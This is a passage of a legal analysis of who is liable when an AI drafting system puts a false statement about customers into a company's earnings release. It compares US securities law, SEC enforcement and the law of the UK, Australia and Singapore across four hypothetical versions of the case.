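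One missed document does not prove that the procedures were bad. In 2024 a New York judge dismissed a disclosure-controls claim against the software company SolarWinds, reasoning that a company can have a sensible system and still make mistakes when using it. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in 2025. Northvale would cite the judge's ruling, and its argument would be good if it had a process for checking large customers and that process failed once. If the process was only to let the drafting system read the database, the SEC could challenge the design itself.

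### What the SEC said in 2026

Since private investors can use so few of these claims, much depends on whether the SEC wants to use its own.

The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters on 30 October 2026 that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). "Our principal concern is that people are making accurate disclosures about material information," he said, adding that where companies fail to do so, "enforcement will be present". He spoke amid investors' worries about an AI bubble and circular deals between technology companies. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reported that his staff were also looking for companies that do not properly disclose their own use of AI. Neither remark was about statements drafted by AI.

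Woodcock's first speech in the job, in May, is more relevant to Northvale. He said that the SEC was not focused on "honest mistakes that cause no investor harm", according to Davis Polk's *New SEC enforcement director highlights division priorities* (2026). Northvale's mistake was honest, but it harmed investors. He also named company accounting and disclosures as a priority.

The most direct statement came from the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, on 3 December. According to a Chinese news report, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), he said that management remains responsible for accurate financial statements and effective internal controls when it uses AI, and cannot pass that responsibility to a technology supplier. He said companies should increase human review until a system's reliability is fully established. They may later stop checking every output as it appears, but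 must keep human oversight. He described over-reliance on AI tools as a failure of human accountability.

His statement concerns financial reporting, and the sentence about Northvale's customers is not part of the company's accounts. The statement is also guidance, so it creates no new liability. But the SEC could quote it against a company that published AI drafts without review, and executives will now find it harder to say that nobody warned them.

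A case is still far from certain. According to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), the SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in the year to September 2026, down from 583 two years earlier, though it still brings some cases that do not involve fraud. The agency has also lost hundreds of enforcement staff, as Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division* reports. Hodgkins, in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*, objects that putting fraud ahead of technical violations departs from decades of practice, in which the SEC enforced preventive rules for their own sake. The disclosure-controls rule is one of those preventive rules, so this shift makes a version A case less likely.

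### Certifications, pay and control

Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and the finance chief must certify every annual and quarterly report, but not earnings releases. They certify that, as far as they know, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact, so an officer who signs in honest ignorance has certified truthfully. They also certify, without that limit, that they have designed disclosure controls, or had them designed under their supervision, and have evaluated how well they work. A finance chief who signs this when nobody has ever evaluated the drafting system is exposed even without knowing about any particular error, though only the SEC can act on it.

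Section 906 is a criminal provision, and it does require knowledge. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the certification was wilful. Section 906 would not apply to anyone in version A.

Section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley, which covers executive pay, comes closer to strict liability. If a company has to restate its accounts because of misconduct, its chief executive and chief financial officer must repay any bonuses they received, and any profits they made from selling the company's shares, in the 12 months after the false accounts came out. The Ninth Circuit held in *SEC v. Jensen* (2016) that the misconduct need not be their own.

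SEC Rule 10D-1, which the stock exchanges put into effect in 2023, applies even without misconduct. If a listed company restates its accounts, it must recover any incentive pay from the previous three years that executives would not have earned on the correct figures. Suppose Northvale's drafting system put a sale in the wrong quarter, nobody noticed, and the finance chief received a bonus of $600,000 that would have been $450,000 on the correct figures. If Northvale restates, the finance chief owes it $150,000, however careful the review was. Northvale must collect the money or risk losing its listing, and none of it goes to the investors who bought at the wrong price.

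Neither rule applies in version A, because the sentence about customers does not change the accounts. Both rules would matter a great deal if companies let models prepare the figures as well as the text.

Control-person liability makes those who control a wrongdoer liable too. Section 20(a) of the Exchange Act provides a good-faith defence, and Section 15 of the Securities Act protects people who had no reason to know the relevant facts. Claims under either section depend on someone else's violation, so they fail if the underlying claim fails. In Abengoa, the Second Circuit restored the Section 15 claims because the Section 11 claims had survived. In Shoals, the judge dismissed most of the control claims because the investors had not shown that the officers and directors had control.

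In version A, investors who bought after the earnings release cannot use Section 20(a), because there was no fraud for which the finance chief could be liable as a control person. The SEC can use it, because it can base the claim on violations that don't require intent. In 2009 it charged two executives of Nature's Sunshine, a supplements company, as control persons for failures in the company's records and internal controls, without alleging that they had taken part. Each paid $25,000.

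### Negligent misrepresentation and consumer protection

Outside securities law, the obvious claim for a careless false statement is negligent misrepresentation. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and gave them false information without reasonable care, and that reasonably relying on it caused them a loss.

The best-known AI case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's small-claims tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. It also linked to another page of the website, which said the airline would not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

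The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it had not explained why a customer should check one page of its site against another. Moffatt won C$812.02, including interest and fees.

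The decision binds no other court, and the sum was small. But its reasoning would apply easily to the investor who asked Northvale's chatbot whether a large customer was leaving. The chatbot's answer was meant for that investor, which makes the duty of care and reliance much easier to show than for a reader of a press release. A prominent warning that the chatbot's answers may be wrong could still defeat the claim by making the reliance unreasonable.

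Buyers who relied on the earnings release have a far weaker claim. US courts usually limit this duty to a small group of people whom the defendant meant to guide, because they fear what Judge Cardozo in 1931 called liability "to an indeterminate class". State courts generally don't apply the fraud-on-the-market presumption, so each plaintiff must show that they relied on the statement. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 also bars most state-law class actions by investors over false statements about listed shares. An investor who lost $9,000 could still sue alone, but would probably spend more than that on lawyers.

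Consumer protection law can also apply without intent. Under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids deceptive practices, the commission has to prove only that a statement was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. Consumers cannot sue under Section 5, but they can sue under most states' versions of it. These laws work well against a company whose chatbot misdescribes its products, but they rarely help investors misled about shares, because many state courts hold that securities are not consumer goods or that securities law already covers them.

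### Statutes that bar blaming the AI

At least two US states have passed statutes that bar Air Canada's argument. Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". They can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 rules out the defence, under the state's consumer protection laws, that generative AI "made the violative statement".

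Neither statute supplies the scienter that an investor must prove under Rule 10b-5. In version A, Northvale defends the claim by arguing that the investor has not proved that any person meant to deceive, so it does not need to argue that the model acted on its own. A state also cannot change what a federal claim requires. The Utah law is limited even in consumer cases, because the state's list of deceptive practices covers suppliers who act "knowingly or intentionally". A supplier cannot blame the AI for a false claim, but may still be able to argue that nobody knew the claim was false.

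Other state laws could indirectly affect proof of intent by creating evidence. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a wave of statutes that require AI companies to publish reports or file them with regulators. It cites a suit against General Motors and its driverless-car subsidiary, Cruise, whose car struck a pedestrian in 2023 and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. A Michigan judge compared that account with what the company had to tell regulators and found the difference sufficient to plead both falsity and scienter. Such records help investors only when someone at the company knew what was in them.

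### Who has no remedy

In version A, the investor who bought 1,000 shares on the exchange after Northvale's earnings release has no realistic private claim, and neither do others who bought that way. Buyers in the offering can recover almost automatically for the same sentence. People who bought on the exchange at the time of the offering usually cannot, because they can't trace their shares to it. Shareholders who only held their shares have no claim under Rule 10b-5 or Section 11, and they indirectly bear the cost of whatever Northvale pays the others.

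Exchange buyers' best hope is that the SEC brings a case and distributes the money it collects to investors. According to the SEC (2026), it returned about $731 million to more than 250,000 investors in the year to September 2026, an average of less than $3,000 each. But the penalty for a reporting or controls violation without fraud may be a tiny fraction of what investors lost, as it was for First American.

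The table sets out each route and how it applies to version A.

| Route | Who can sue | State of mind | Main defence | Remedy | Version A: earnings release | Version A: offering document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11 | Buyers who can trace their shares | None for the company; negligence for others | Due diligence (not for the company) | Damages up to the offering price | No | Yes |
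| Section 12(a)(2) | Buyers, against their seller | Negligence | Reasonable care | Price back, or damages | No | Yes |
| Section 17(a)(2) and (3) | SEC | Negligence | Reasonable care | Penalty, injunction, return of profits | Only if linked to a sale of shares | Yes |
| Section 13(a) reports | SEC | None | Statement true or immaterial | Penalty, injunction | Yes | If a report repeats the sentence |
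| Books and records | SEC | None for the company | Records reasonably accurate | Penalty, injunction | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Disclosure controls | SEC | None | Sound design, isolated error | Penalty, order to improve | Likely if no check existed | Likely if no check existed |
| Section 302 certification | SEC | Knowledge for accuracy; none stated for the controls part | Honest belief, or controls evaluated | Penalty, bar from office | No | If a quarterly report repeats the sentence |
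| Section 906 certification | Prosecutors | Knowledge | No knowledge | Prison, fine | No | No |
| Recovery of pay | Company; SEC under section 304 | None for the executive | No restatement | Repayment to the company | No | No |
| Control person | Investors or SEC | Depends on the underlying claim | Good faith, or no reason to know | Shared liability | SEC only | Yes, through Section 11 |
| Negligent misrepresentation | People the company meant to guide | Negligence | No duty, or unreasonable reliance | Damages | Very unlikely, but plausible for a chatbot's answer | Possible, but Section 11 is easier |
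| Consumer protection | Regulators; consumers under state law | Often none | Shares not covered | Penalty, damages | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

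## How the United Kingdom, Australia and Singapore answer the same question

If Northvale had listed its shares in London, Sydney or Singapore, the investor who lost $9,000 would have a different chance of recovering the money. English law is less favorable to investors than most US courts are, but it gives prosecutors considerable power. Australian law lets investors sue without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Singapore's highest court has decided whose knowledge counts when a program acts on its own, but the case involved a trading algorithm rather than a false statement.

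### Honest belief in English law

In English law, the civil claim for fraud is deceit, and courts still apply the test from *Derry v Peek* (1889). A tramway company's prospectus stated that it had the right to use steam power, but it needed consent from the Board of Trade, a government department, which later refused it for most of the line. Sir Henry Peek had bought shares because of the prospectus, and he sued the directors after the company failed. The directors had thought the consent was a formality.

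The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, found for the directors. Lord Herschell explained that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or makes it recklessly, not caring whether it is true. An honest belief defeats the claim even if it is unreasonable. Most US courts can find recklessness when the danger of misleading people was too obvious to miss, but in England an obvious danger is only evidence that the speaker did not believe what they said. Northvale's finance chief believed the release in all four versions, so a deceit claim against them would fail.

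An approver who skims past a sentence is harder to classify, since someone who never took the sentence in has no belief about it, honest or otherwise. The Court of Appeal considered a similar case in *Angus v Clifford* (1891). A prospectus claimed that engineers had prepared their reports for the directors, when they had worked for the sellers. The directors had read the words without thinking about them, and the court found no fraud. Lord Justice Bowen explained that "not caring" means indifference to the truth, not a failure to take care. Under that reasoning, a finance chief who skims one draft is probably not liable for fraud, but one who approves every draft unread and would not mind if some were false may be.

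English law also has a clear answer for version B. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the owner of a bungalow knew that it had bad foundations, but his estate agent did not and told a buyer that a building society would readily lend on it. The buyer lost the case. The trial judge, Patrick Devlin, had said that adding one innocent state of mind to another does not produce a dishonest one, and Posner wrote something similar about corporate scienter half a century later.

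### What investors can claim from a listed UK company

Investors seldom need to sue in deceit over company announcements, because section 90A and Schedule 10A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 give them a claim against the company. The claim covers information that the company publishes through a recognised channel, normally a regulatory news service, so Northvale's release would qualify but its chatbot's answers probably would not. The investor must have reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result.

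The investor must also show that a "person discharging managerial responsibilities" knew the statement was untrue or misleading, or was reckless about it. If a company has a board, only its directors count as such persons. The first full trial under these provisions ended in 2022, when a judge found that the chief executive and finance chief of the software company Autonomy had known its published information was misleading.

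The limit to directors matters most in versions C and D. The sales vice president lied and the investor relations manager hid a warning, and most US courts would probably impute the investor relations manager's state of mind to the company. In England neither employee's state of mind counts unless that employee is a director. A finance chief usually sits on the board, but Northvale's believed the release. Northvale would therefore owe the investor nothing under Schedule 10A in any of the four versions. The Schedule also bars most direct claims against individuals over the same information.

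Reliance is another obstacle, because England has no settled equivalent of the fraud-on-the-market presumption. In 2024 a High Court judge threw out claims against Barclays by investors who had not read what the bank published, but in 2025 another judge refused to do the same in a case against Standard Chartered.

Investors can claim over a misleading prospectus without proving fraud. Parliament created this claim in 1890 in response to *Derry v Peek*, and since January 2026 the rules have been in the Public Offers and Admissions to Trading Regulations 2024. Unlike a US company sued under Section 11, a UK company can escape liability by proving that it made reasonable enquiries and reasonably believed the statement. Northvale would struggle to prove that, because nobody asked about its nine or fewer largest customers.

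The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK markets, can bring a case more easily than investors can. It can act against anyone who spread information that they knew, or should have known, was false. In 2017 it used an earlier version of this rule to make the supermarket chain Tesco pay investors about £85 million over a trading update that overstated expected profits. The regulator did not suggest that Tesco's board knew the update was false, only that people at a high level below the board knew or should have known. A case like that would cover version C or D, which Schedule 10A doesn't.

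### Senior managers and the crimes of a company

English criminal law used to be even narrower than Schedule 10A. A prosecutor had to show that the company's "directing mind and will", usually a board member, had committed the crime. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 replaced this test for economic crimes, including fraud. From December 2023 a company was guilty if a senior manager committed the offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority.

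Parliament has since replaced that provision too. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that section 250 of the new Act extends the senior-manager test to every UK offence, for conduct after 29 June 2026. A senior manager is anyone, whatever their title, who plays a significant role in making decisions about, managing or organising all or a substantial part of the company's activities. The firm notes that prosecutors had brought no case under the 2023 version.

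The sales vice president in version C probably meets that definition. A dishonest false entry can itself be a crime, because the Fraud Act 2006 covers false representations made to machines as well as people. If the vice president entered the false data to protect a bonus, Northvale could in principle be guilty of a fraud of which it was a victim. Slaughter and May gives the similar example of a manager who diverts company money to their own account, and notes that section 250 does not require the manager to intend to benefit the company. Good compliance procedures are not a defence. Prosecutors would probably decide that such a case was not in the public interest, but the statute would allow it.

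The investor relations manager in version D probably isn't a senior manager, since investor relations is rarely a substantial part of a company's activities. For fraud by more junior people like him, prosecutors can use the offence of failing to prevent fraud.

### Failing to prevent fraud

Section 199 of the UK's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* took effect on 1 September 2025. It makes a large organisation guilty of an offence if a person associated with it commits a listed fraud offence, intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. An organisation is large if it meets at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. It has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. Dechert's *The UK's New Failure to Prevent Fraud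 Offence* (2025) notes that the offence also covers organisations abroad if the fraud has a link to the UK, so the original American Northvale could be liable if it misled British investors.

This means prosecutors need not show that any senior person knew, but somebody still has to commit the underlying fraud. The most likely offence is fraud by false representation. The person must dishonestly make a false statement, know that it is "or might be" untrue or misleading, and intend to make a gain or expose someone to a loss.

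To satisfy the words "might be", the courts require actual knowledge that the particular statement might be untrue. It is not enough that the person should have realised it, or that they knew language models can make mistakes. Otherwise, anyone who approves AI drafts would meet this part of the offence every quarter. The dishonesty requirement is the more important safeguard. Under *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017), the court establishes what the person actually believed about the facts, then asks whether ordinary decent people would call the conduct dishonest. They are unlikely to say so of someone who publishes a draft after an honest 20-minute review.

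WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) describes a worse case, in which an AI-written announcement presents a project as a profitable contract while negotiations are still going on. The people approving it want a higher share price before the results come out, and they assume they can blame a system failure if anyone questions the announcement later. Their own words and plans would establish dishonesty, and their employer would then have to show that its procedures were reasonable.

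In version D, the manager's conduct could amount to fraud if he removed the warning because he feared the sentence was false and wanted the good news to stand. He wanted the quarter to look solid, which benefits Northvale. The benefit is less obvious in version C, because the vice president mainly wanted a bonus. But the Home Office's *Guidance to organisations on the offence of failure to prevent fraud* treats a salesperson who mis-sells to earn commission as also intending to benefit the employer, since the employer gets the sales. A prosecutor could argue that hiding a lost customer helps the company in the same way.

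### Whether a model can be the associated person

In version A, no human committed fraud. A prosecutor could still use section 199 if the drafting system itself counted as a "person" associated with Northvale and had committed fraud.

The Act defines associated persons as employees, agents, subsidiaries and anyone who "otherwise performs services for or on behalf of" the organisation. A model that drafts releases arguably performs a service, but the definition covers only persons, and in English statutes "person" means a human being or a body such as a company. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that publishes opinions on how English law applies to new technology, issued a legal statement on harm caused by AI. According to the law firm Freshfields, it starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable. The statement covers private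 law, including deceit, but the premise also applies to criminal law. Even if a court stretched the word "person" to include a model, the model would have to act dishonestly and intend to benefit Northvale.

The company that supplies the model is a legal person, so a prosecutor might turn to it instead. The Home Office guidance distinguishes people who act for an organisation from those who only provide services to it, such as outside lawyers and accountants, and a supplier of a general-purpose model seems closer to the second group. The supplier would also need to have committed a fraud of its own.

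Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, reaches a similar conclusion about the UK and Canada. In both countries a company is liable only through an individual's wrong, unless liability is strict, so a claim fails if nobody can prove one. He thinks gaps in liability are rare because most harm from AI results from human failures in testing, deployment or supervision. One of the two gaps he accepts arises when an offence requires knowledge or intent that nobody behind the system had, which is the situation in version A. He sees more promise in US theories such as collective scienter, but he relies partly on a trial court decision from 2000, and the appeals courts have since given investors much less than he suggests.

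### Misleading conduct in Australia

Section 1041H of Australia's Corporations Act 2001 forbids conduct relating to financial products, including shares, that is misleading or deceptive or likely to be. The company's state of mind is irrelevant, so even an honest and careful company can break the rule. Investors who bought on the exchange can recover losses caused by the conduct. Those who bought under a misleading prospectus have to use separate provisions of the Act, which have their own defences.

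Northvale's release was misleading in all four versions, so the company would normally be liable in each. The finance chief's sincere belief would make no difference. Arguing that a model wrote the sentence would not help either, because the release is Northvale's own conduct.

Australia's rule on forecasts is almost the reverse of the US safe harbour. A statement about the future counts as misleading if the person who made it had no reasonable grounds for it. If a chatbot made a forecast that no officer had approved, an investor might find it impossible to challenge under US law, but in Australia the fact that nobody had considered the forecast would help the investor.

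Since 2021, however, investors whose claim is really that a company broke its duty to keep the market informed have had to show at least negligence. Investors must also prove their loss. In *TPT Patrol v Myer* (2019), the department store chain Myer had told the market that its profit would rise and did not correct this when it learned otherwise. The judge found that Myer had broken the law, but analysts had never believed the forecast, so the shares had probably not been overpriced. Northvale's investor would find it easier to prove loss, because the share price fell 18% once the truth came out.

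Individuals who merely helped a company mislead the market have more protection than the company. In *Yorke v Lucas* (1985), Lucas passed on false figures about a business's turnover. *Unconscionability and Accountability*, a post on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2024), reproduces a judgment explaining that he was not liable as an accessory because he did not know the figures were false and so had not intentionally taken part. Accessories are liable only if they knew the essential facts or were wilfully blind to them, and recklessness is not enough. The finance chief would therefore escape accessory liability, though an investor might argue that approving the release was also the finance chief's own misleading conduct, which would not require knowledge. The manager in version D would be liable as an accessory only if the warning had told him that the customer was leaving or he had deliberately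 avoided finding out.

### Systems intentionality

Intent still matters in Australia for claims in deceit and for some penalties. In these cases, the Corporations Act lets a court treat an employee's state of mind as the company's, but only if a single person had that state of mind. Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, proposes a way round that requirement in *Catching the corporate conscience* (2022). She argues that a company shows its state of mind through its systems, policies and practices, an idea she calls systems intentionality.

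*Rethinking Corporate Groups* (Bant, 2025) uses a cake recipe to explain how following a process shows intent. Someone who follows a recipe shows that they mean to bake that cake, whether they fold in the flour by hand or use a food processor. A helper's private thoughts don't matter as long as the helper does the step. If the cook claims to be making a cake but keeps producing pancakes, the natural conclusion is that the cook is using a pancake recipe. The cook can answer that something went wrong, but has to prove it, and that answer gets weaker each time the cook makes pancakes again.

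The theory is therefore based on what a system does and which steps its owner left out. Bant also argues that a company can be taken to know the critical features of a system, since it could hardly run the system successfully without knowing them. This view differs from the extended-mind theory, under which Northvale would be treated as knowing what was stored in its database. It is closer to US proposals to infer a company's intent from its structure.

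For version A, Northvale would call the sentence a system error. Bant accepts that genuine errors happen, such as a broken food processor, but thinks an error is hard to prove when the company has used the system only once. Northvale's defence would be stronger if earlier releases had been accurate and it corrected this one quickly. But if the system had been dropping bad news for two years and nobody had changed the settings, a court could infer that the company wanted releases without bad news, even if every employee denied it.

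Version C would probably count as a system error, because it resembles another of Bant's examples, in which a relative sabotages the mixture. In version D, one manager removed one warning, which shows little about Northvale. If the company's software stripped every warning from drafts before they reached the approver, the omission would look like the company's choice.

Bant considers automated tools part of the company's conduct and says that "code has no autonomy in decision-making". That description fits a program that charges every customer a fee better than it fits a language model, which can write something its owner neither chose nor could have predicted. Intent is easiest to infer from a system's output when the output is regular, so the theory works better against a drafting system that always slants its statements the same way than against one that invents something once.

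### What the High Court decided

The High Court, Australia's highest court, considered the theory in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). Captain Cook College sold online courses that students paid for with government loans. Its recruiters sometimes signed up people who were unsuitable or did not know they had enrolled. In September 2015 the college removed two safeguards against this, one of which had led staff to withdraw students they could not reach. It kept collecting fees, and each student owed the government the fee plus 20%.

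The consumer regulator accused the college of unconscionable conduct, which means conduct that seriously offends accepted commercial standards, but did not allege dishonesty. The college argued that it had never intended the risks to come about. All seven judges ruled against it.

Two of them, Justices Gordon and Edelman, used reasoning like Bant's. Gordon wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems. Edelman wrote that a company can have an intention through a system built with the authority of its senior people, including one that uses automated processes. Bant considers the requirement of senior authority too narrow, because it could let executives plead ignorance of a practice that everyone below them followed. She also argues that two other judges endorsed the relevant part of Gordon's reasoning.

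*The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, an article on the University of Melbourne's Pursuit website, overstates the High Court's decision when it says the court found that corporations think and act directly through their systems, with huge implications for wrongdoing through AI. Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot reached the same result from what the college knew and did, without needing a theory of corporate minds, and Bant herself describes the court's endorsement as partial. The college had also chosen to remove safeguards against a risk it knew about. A court could apply the same reasoning to a company that switched off the checks on its drafting system to save money, but a company whose system made a mistake nobody foresaw is a different case.

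### The programmer's knowledge in Singapore

Singapore's leading case is *Quoine v B2C2*. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange with a program, written by Maxime Boonen, one of its directors, that quoted prices automatically. If there were too few other orders to set a price, the program offered to sell one ether for 10 bitcoin, about 250 times the market rate. In April 2017 Quoine failed to update some of its systems, and other orders dried up. Quoine's platform then force-closed some customers' positions by buying ether at B2C2's price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about.

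The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) had to decide whose knowledge mattered when both sides' programs had made the contracts without any human involvement. It chose the programmer's, because the programs were deterministic. The same input always produced the same output, so each program did only what its programmer had told it to do. The majority asked whether Boonen, who wrote B2C2's program, had known or should have known that anyone accepting his price would be making a mistake, and had written the program to exploit it. It accepted the trial judge's finding that he mainly wanted to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. The morning after the trades he had sent an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently", which suggests that he had not set out to exploit a mistake.

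The judges also considered knowledge gained after Boonen wrote the program. That knowledge counts if the programmer or the person running the program learns of a mistake and lets it continue in order to profit. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented because he thought the prices were so extreme that any reasonable trader who learned of them would have seen a mistake at once.

The programmer test fits a language model badly because nobody wrote an instruction that produces Northvale's sentence. The model learned its behaviour from training, and the engineers who trained it had never heard of Northvale's customers. Given the same records on another day, it may also write a different sentence. The people who connected the data, set the standing instructions and typed the prompt had more influence over Northvale's sentence, and each may have had a different state of mind.

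Some of the reasoning in *Quoine* is still relevant. The majority said that a programmer need only foresee the type of mistake, not the precise one. On that approach, a manager who built a drafting system expecting and wanting it to leave out lost customers would not need to know about this particular customer. The reference to whoever runs the program could also cover the manager in version D, who saw the warning before publication. But *Quoine* concerned contract law, where one party's knowledge of the other's mistake can undo a bargain, so a court would have to extend the reasoning before using it to establish fraud.

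Section 199 of Singapore's Securities and Futures Act 2001 already covers carelessness. It forbids a false statement likely to affect the price of securities if the person making it does not care whether it is true, or knows or ought reasonably to have known that it is false. The regulator could argue that Northvale ought to have known about a notice that had been in its database for nine days. The Act also penalises a company whose negligence allowed an employee to break these rules for the company's benefit. It helps investors less, because they can claim compensation only from a wrongdoer who made a profit or avoided a loss, and Northvale was not selling shares.

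### The four versions compared

The answers in the table apply if the finance chief sits on the board, nobody else involved does, and the false sentence appeared only in the earnings release. No court in any of the three countries has decided a case like these.

| Version | UK: investor's claim | UK: prosecution of Northvale | Australia: investor's claim | Singapore: regulator's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
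| A: nobody involved knew | Fails | No underlying fraud | Succeeds | Arguable, if a check would have found the notice |
| B: account manager knew | Fails | No underlying fraud | Succeeds | Arguable, and stronger than in A |
| C: vice president falsified data | Fails | Possible, as a senior manager's crime or a failure to prevent fraud | Succeeds | Possible, if Northvale was negligent in not stopping it |
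| D: manager removed warning | Fails | Possible, as a failure to prevent fraud, if he was dishonest | Succeeds | Strong |

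## Pleading and proving the case

Northvale's internal records would probably show which of the four versions happened. But in a US private suit, investors have to allege particular facts pointing to scienter before they can see any of those records.

### The order of events

In a securities class action, investors file a complaint, the judge appoints one of them to lead the case, and that investor's lawyers usually file a longer complaint. The defendants then ask the judge to dismiss it. Discovery stays on hold while the judge decides, which can take a year or more. If the case goes forward, the investors can demand documents and question witnesses under oath.

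Unlike private plaintiffs, the SEC can subpoena documents and testimony before it decides whether to sue. The strong inference standard applies only to private suits.

Congress let judges lift the pause for specific discovery needed to preserve evidence or prevent undue prejudice. Judges seldom do so merely because investors need the documents to write a better complaint.

### What the drafting records could prove

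The table assumes that Northvale kept every record.

| Record | A: nobody involved knew | B: account manager knew | C: vice president falsified data | D: manager removed warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and standing instructions | Northvale asked for an accurate release | Northvale asked for an accurate release | Nobody told the model to hide a lost customer | The manager asked for the quarter to sound solid |
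| Files the system retrieved | Whether the notice reached the model | Whether the notice reached the model | The false entry was the source of the sentence | What the model had read when it wrote the warning |
| Drafts and warnings | Nobody ignored a warning | Nobody ignored a warning | The false data gave the model nothing to flag | What the warning said, and when it disappeared |
| Approval log | What the finance chief opened in those 20 minutes | Whether the finance chief skipped a required check with account managers | Whether the finance chief checked the sentence against the false record | The finance chief received a copy without the warning |
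| History of the customer database | Nobody who worked on the release had opened the notice | When the account manager opened the notice | Who changed the record, and when | Whether the manager had opened the notice himself |

The database history nearly proves version C by itself, and the drafts do the same for version D. The approval log is weaker evidence, because it can show that a document was open for 20 minutes but not what the finance chief read or believed.

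Northvale cannot use these records at the start either. On a motion to dismiss, a judge normally considers only the complaint and the documents it relies on, so Northvale would have to wait until later in the case to present a log showing a careful review.

### Former employees and the *Elanco* decision

Investors' lawyers usually look for former employees who will talk, often anonymously. A recent Seventh Circuit decision shows that courts may give these accounts little weight if the witnesses did not deal with the executives.

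Elanco sells medicines for pets and farm animals. Investors alleged that it pressed distributors to buy far more than vets and farmers needed, while its chief executive, Jeffrey Simmons, and its finance chief, Todd Young, told the market that underlying demand was strong. In May 2020 Elanco announced that it had cut distributors' stock by about $60 million, and its shares fell 13%. The complaint relied on five anonymous former employees.

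In *Hunter v. Elanco Animal Health Incorporated*, Judge Pryor (2026) steeply discounted four of them because nothing in their jobs suggested that they knew first-hand what Simmons and Young were thinking. One of the four had managed the account of Elanco's largest distributor and attended at least two management meetings.

The fifth was a vice president who met both men regularly and said that senior executives had challenged Simmons over the practice. Pryor gave this account real weight and agreed that it made fraud plausible. But she found it more likely that the two men honestly believed in a lawful sales strategy. The sales were real, and product returns had fallen from 0.6% of net revenue to 0.2%. The complaint also did not include Simmons's response to the executives. The investors argued that he and Young wanted a high share price to help pay for acquisitions, but Pryor gave this no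 weight because every executive wants one.

At Northvale, the account manager in version B could confirm that she knew about the customer, but not that the finance chief did. An engineer could explain how the drafting software handled warnings, but not whether the investor relations manager had read this one. Under *Elanco*, neither would help much with scienter. A colleague who had heard the investor relations manager talk about the warning would be far more useful. Some people will refuse to help because their anonymity lasts only until discovery.

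The Elanco investors also sued under Section 11, which doesn't require intent. The trial judge found those claims "bestrewn with averments of fraud" and applied the stricter rule for pleading fraud, and the Seventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal. Buyers in Northvale's offering should therefore plead their Section 11 claim as a simple false statement, without accusing anyone of lying.

### Regulators, whistleblowers and Delaware records requests

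A regulator's published order can supply the particular facts that a complaint needs. But investigation files are usually confidential, and investors must sue within two years of discovering the facts and five years of the violation, so a slow investigation may finish too late to help.

Whistleblowers have more reason to go to the SEC than to investors' lawyers. The SEC pays them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to sanctions above $1 million, and it protects their identities. Investors benefit mostly when the tip leads to a public case.

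If Northvale is a Delaware company, a current shareholder with a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing can demand some of its records under section 220 of the state's corporate statute. Since Delaware amended the section in 2025, these demands have mostly covered formal documents, such as board minutes and papers given to directors, and rarely prompts or drafts. A board paper about earlier errors in the drafting system would still help show that somebody knew of the danger.

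### Facts too important for executives to miss

Under the core operations doctrine, investors without a good inside witness can argue that a fact was so important that senior executives must have known it. Judge Mendoza (2026), in *Construction Laborers Pension Trust of Greater St. Louis v. Funko Inc*, gave the doctrine unusual force in the Ninth Circuit.

Funko makes vinyl figures of film and television characters. In 2022 it moved stock to a huge new warehouse in Arizona before its new software was ready. Workers tracked products with spreadsheets and handwritten notes, and had to investigate as many as 120 cases of missing stock a day. Meanwhile, Funko's filings described poor inventory management and software failures as things that could go wrong. Its shares fell 59% that November after it reported higher-than-expected costs, according to A&O Shearman's *Ninth Circuit Partially Revives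 Putative Class Action Against Manufacturer* (2026).

The trial judge dismissed the case because the complaint gave no specific facts showing that the chief executive and finance chief knew of the problems. The Ninth Circuit revived part of the case in February 2026. The core operations doctrine usually only supports other evidence, but it is enough by itself in rare cases where it would be "absurd to suggest" that management did not know.

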